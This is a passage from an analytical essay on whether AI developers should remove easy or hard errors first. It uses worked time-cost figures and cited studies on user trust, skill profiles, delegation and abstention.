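Users notice 90% of the errors on easy tasks and 30% of those on hard tasks. When they notice an error, they do the task themselves, which takes one minute if it is easy and ten if it is hard. When they miss an error, they lose 30 minutes later.

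| | Before | 20 easy errors removed | 20 hard errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| Errors users notice | 36 | 18 | 30 |
| Errors users miss | 44 | 42 | 30 |
| Judged accuracy | 96.4% | 98.2% | 97.0% |
| Minutes lost to errors | 1,518 | 1,440 | 1,038 |

Removing the errors on easy tasks saves 78 minutes, while removing those on hard tasks saves 480. Removing the errors on easy tasks improves the system's reputation three times as much, but most of them did little damage.

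Removing easy errors could still be the better choice if it persuades people to use the system for hard tasks they now do themselves. In the figures above, the system saves an average of 6.4 minutes on each hard task, after accounting for its errors. To make up the 402-minute difference, users would have to give the system about 63 more hard tasks per 1,000 existing requests than they would if the developer had removed the hard errors instead.

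The diagram experiment gives a rough idea of whether this is likely. Anthis and colleagues found that people bid about one cent less after seeing easy errors than after seeing hard ones. If every price up to 50 cents was equally likely, a one-cent increase from an average bid of 24 cents would raise use by about 4%, or 40 requests per 1,000. That is less than 63, but the estimate is uncertain, with a range from about 40 fewer requests to 125 more. The tool in that experiment also failed on 10–50% of the tasks people saw, so removing a few rare errors would probably have a smaller effect.

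The parenting chatbot results suggest the effect could be larger. People who saw the chatbot's more reasonable errors were about a quarter more likely to choose it than people who saw its stranger ones. But the two groups saw different errors on equally easy questions, and they were choosing whether to use the chatbot at all.

A developer should therefore usually remove the hard errors first when users check the answers and already use the system for hard work. Easy errors should come first when they are the main reason people avoid the system, which a developer could test by giving randomly chosen users a version without these errors. Easy errors also matter more when no one reads the answers, such as when the system sends its output directly to another program. In that case all 20 easy errors would go unnoticed and do as much harm as 20 hard ones.

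The example treats all errors as equally hard to fix, but real errors often come in clusters. Gans shows that adding one known point reduces error most when the point is in the middle of the longest gap. In his example with gaps of 2 and 8, a point in the longer gap reduces the average squared error 16 times as much as one in the shorter gap. This favours removing whichever cluster affects the most requests, whether people find those requests easy or hard.

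### When fewer visible errors lead to misplaced trust

Removing easy errors also removes a warning to users. In the example, users miss 55% of errors at first and 70% after the developer removes the easy ones. Most of the remaining errors are ones users cannot see, and the system now looks almost flawless.

If users respond by checking less carefully, they may lose more time than they gain. Suppose they now notice only 15% of the hard errors instead of 30%. They miss nine more errors and lose another 180 minutes, which leaves them 102 minutes worse off than before the improvement. Using the system more could offset this loss, but each additional hard task would also save less time because users would miss more of the errors.

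No experiment described here has measured whether people check less after easy errors disappear, but there is reason to think they might. Zhou and colleagues found that people often accept wrong answers to hard questions, and Papenmeier and colleagues showed that a classifier can seem more accurate just because its mistakes are harder to spot. Morris and colleagues warn that strong performance in some areas can lead users to overestimate a system's weakest abilities, much as people expected more of ChatGPT after it solved a hard problem.

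After an update, a developer can check whether users still catch hard errors by asking a sample of them to review answers it knows to be wrong. If they catch fewer than before, the developer can remove more hard errors or have a specialist review the riskiest answers. This is better than leaving easy errors in place as a warning, because easy errors waste users' time and may discourage people from using the system for tasks it does reliably.

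### Giving easy cases to a person or a simple program

A system that fails easy cases can still be useful if a person handles those cases and leaves the hard ones to the system, as in the earlier example of aid B. Most participants in the delegation experiment eventually divided the work this way.

That division of work makes sense only if the system fails often enough on easy tasks. In the developer's example, doing all 600 easy tasks by hand would take 600 minutes and avoid only 78 minutes of losses. It would save time only if the system failed on more than about a quarter of them, ignoring the time needed to read the answers. The person with aid B had to look at every trial anyway, so deciding the easy ones took no extra effort.

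Checking answers takes people less effort than doing the tasks themselves, but it works only where checking is simple. In Zhou and colleagues' second study, people checked answers well for easy additions and many anagrams, but did worse on the other tasks, even when the questions seemed easy to them.

A simple program is often a better choice than a person. Ordinary software can add two numbers or count the letters in a word without error, so an AI system could pass such requests to it. Recognising these requests is difficult, particularly when a sum is part of a longer request. Zhou and colleagues excluded tool-using models, so their results don't show how many easy errors this would remove. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores show that changes outside the model can make a large difference, but the better harness managed the model's context rather than passing the puzzles to another program.

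### Stating where a system fails

Morris and colleagues want developers to publish skill profiles in model cards, the documents that describe what a model can do. They also suggest tutorials that let new users watch a model succeed at some tasks and fail at others. They did not test these ideas on users, and they acknowledge that the information might confuse people.

In the assembly-line game, people learned a simple, consistent pattern of errors, and Anthis and colleagues suggest that a clear pattern may matter more to users than a humanlike one. But the ship experiments found little benefit from showing an aid's confidence, and participants in Zhou and colleagues' study accepted wrong answers to questions they knew were hard. A general warning that hard questions are risky may therefore change little.

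A statement that lists easy failures mostly covers errors users would notice themselves. In the developer's example, it would be more useful to tell users that the system gets 15% of hard requests wrong and that they miss most of those errors. If a system is reliable on hard requests, saying so could stop users from taking an easy failure as evidence that it isn't.

Gans recommends that providers report performance separately for each category of task, so that organisations can weight the results by their own workload. This would help a company choose a system, but might not help an employee decide whether to trust a particular answer. These reports would also need regular updates. A warning based on the ARC-AGI-3 scores of March 2026 would have been badly out of date by September.

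Information can also lower people's opinion of a system without helping them use it better, as the black-box presentation in the delegation experiment may have done. A test of published profiles should therefore measure both whether people trust the system less and whether they assign tasks more accurately.

### Declining to answer

A system can also abstain when it is likely to be wrong. This is a practical version of the selective use in Gans's model, except that the system does the selecting instead of the user. The system needs a signal that separates probable errors from correct answers.

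Suppose the system in the developer's example has a signal that flags half of its 60 errors on hard tasks, but also 10% of its 340 correct answers on them. If it declines all the flagged requests, users must do 64 more hard tasks themselves. They save 420 minutes on the 30 errors and lose 340 minutes on the 34 correct answers, for a net gain of 80 minutes. If the signal flags only a third of the errors, users lose 60 minutes overall. Abstaining is more valuable when missed errors do more harm, as they often do in medicine or law.

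Zhou and colleagues' results show that the older models did not abstain in this useful way, because their avoidance did not rise as fast as their errors. The researchers recommend trying to train models to abstain, and their results don't show that this would fail. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that declines a task could also recommend a model better suited to it.

Abstaining on easy tasks could damage trust too. A user may think a system that declines to add two small numbers is as incompetent as one that gets the sum wrong, although the refusal does not mislead anyone. None of the experiments on easy errors compared these two responses. Such a comparison would also have to track what share of requests the system answers, because a developer can make any system look more accurate by having it decline the difficult ones. Gans recommends reporting that share alongside the value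 users get from the system.
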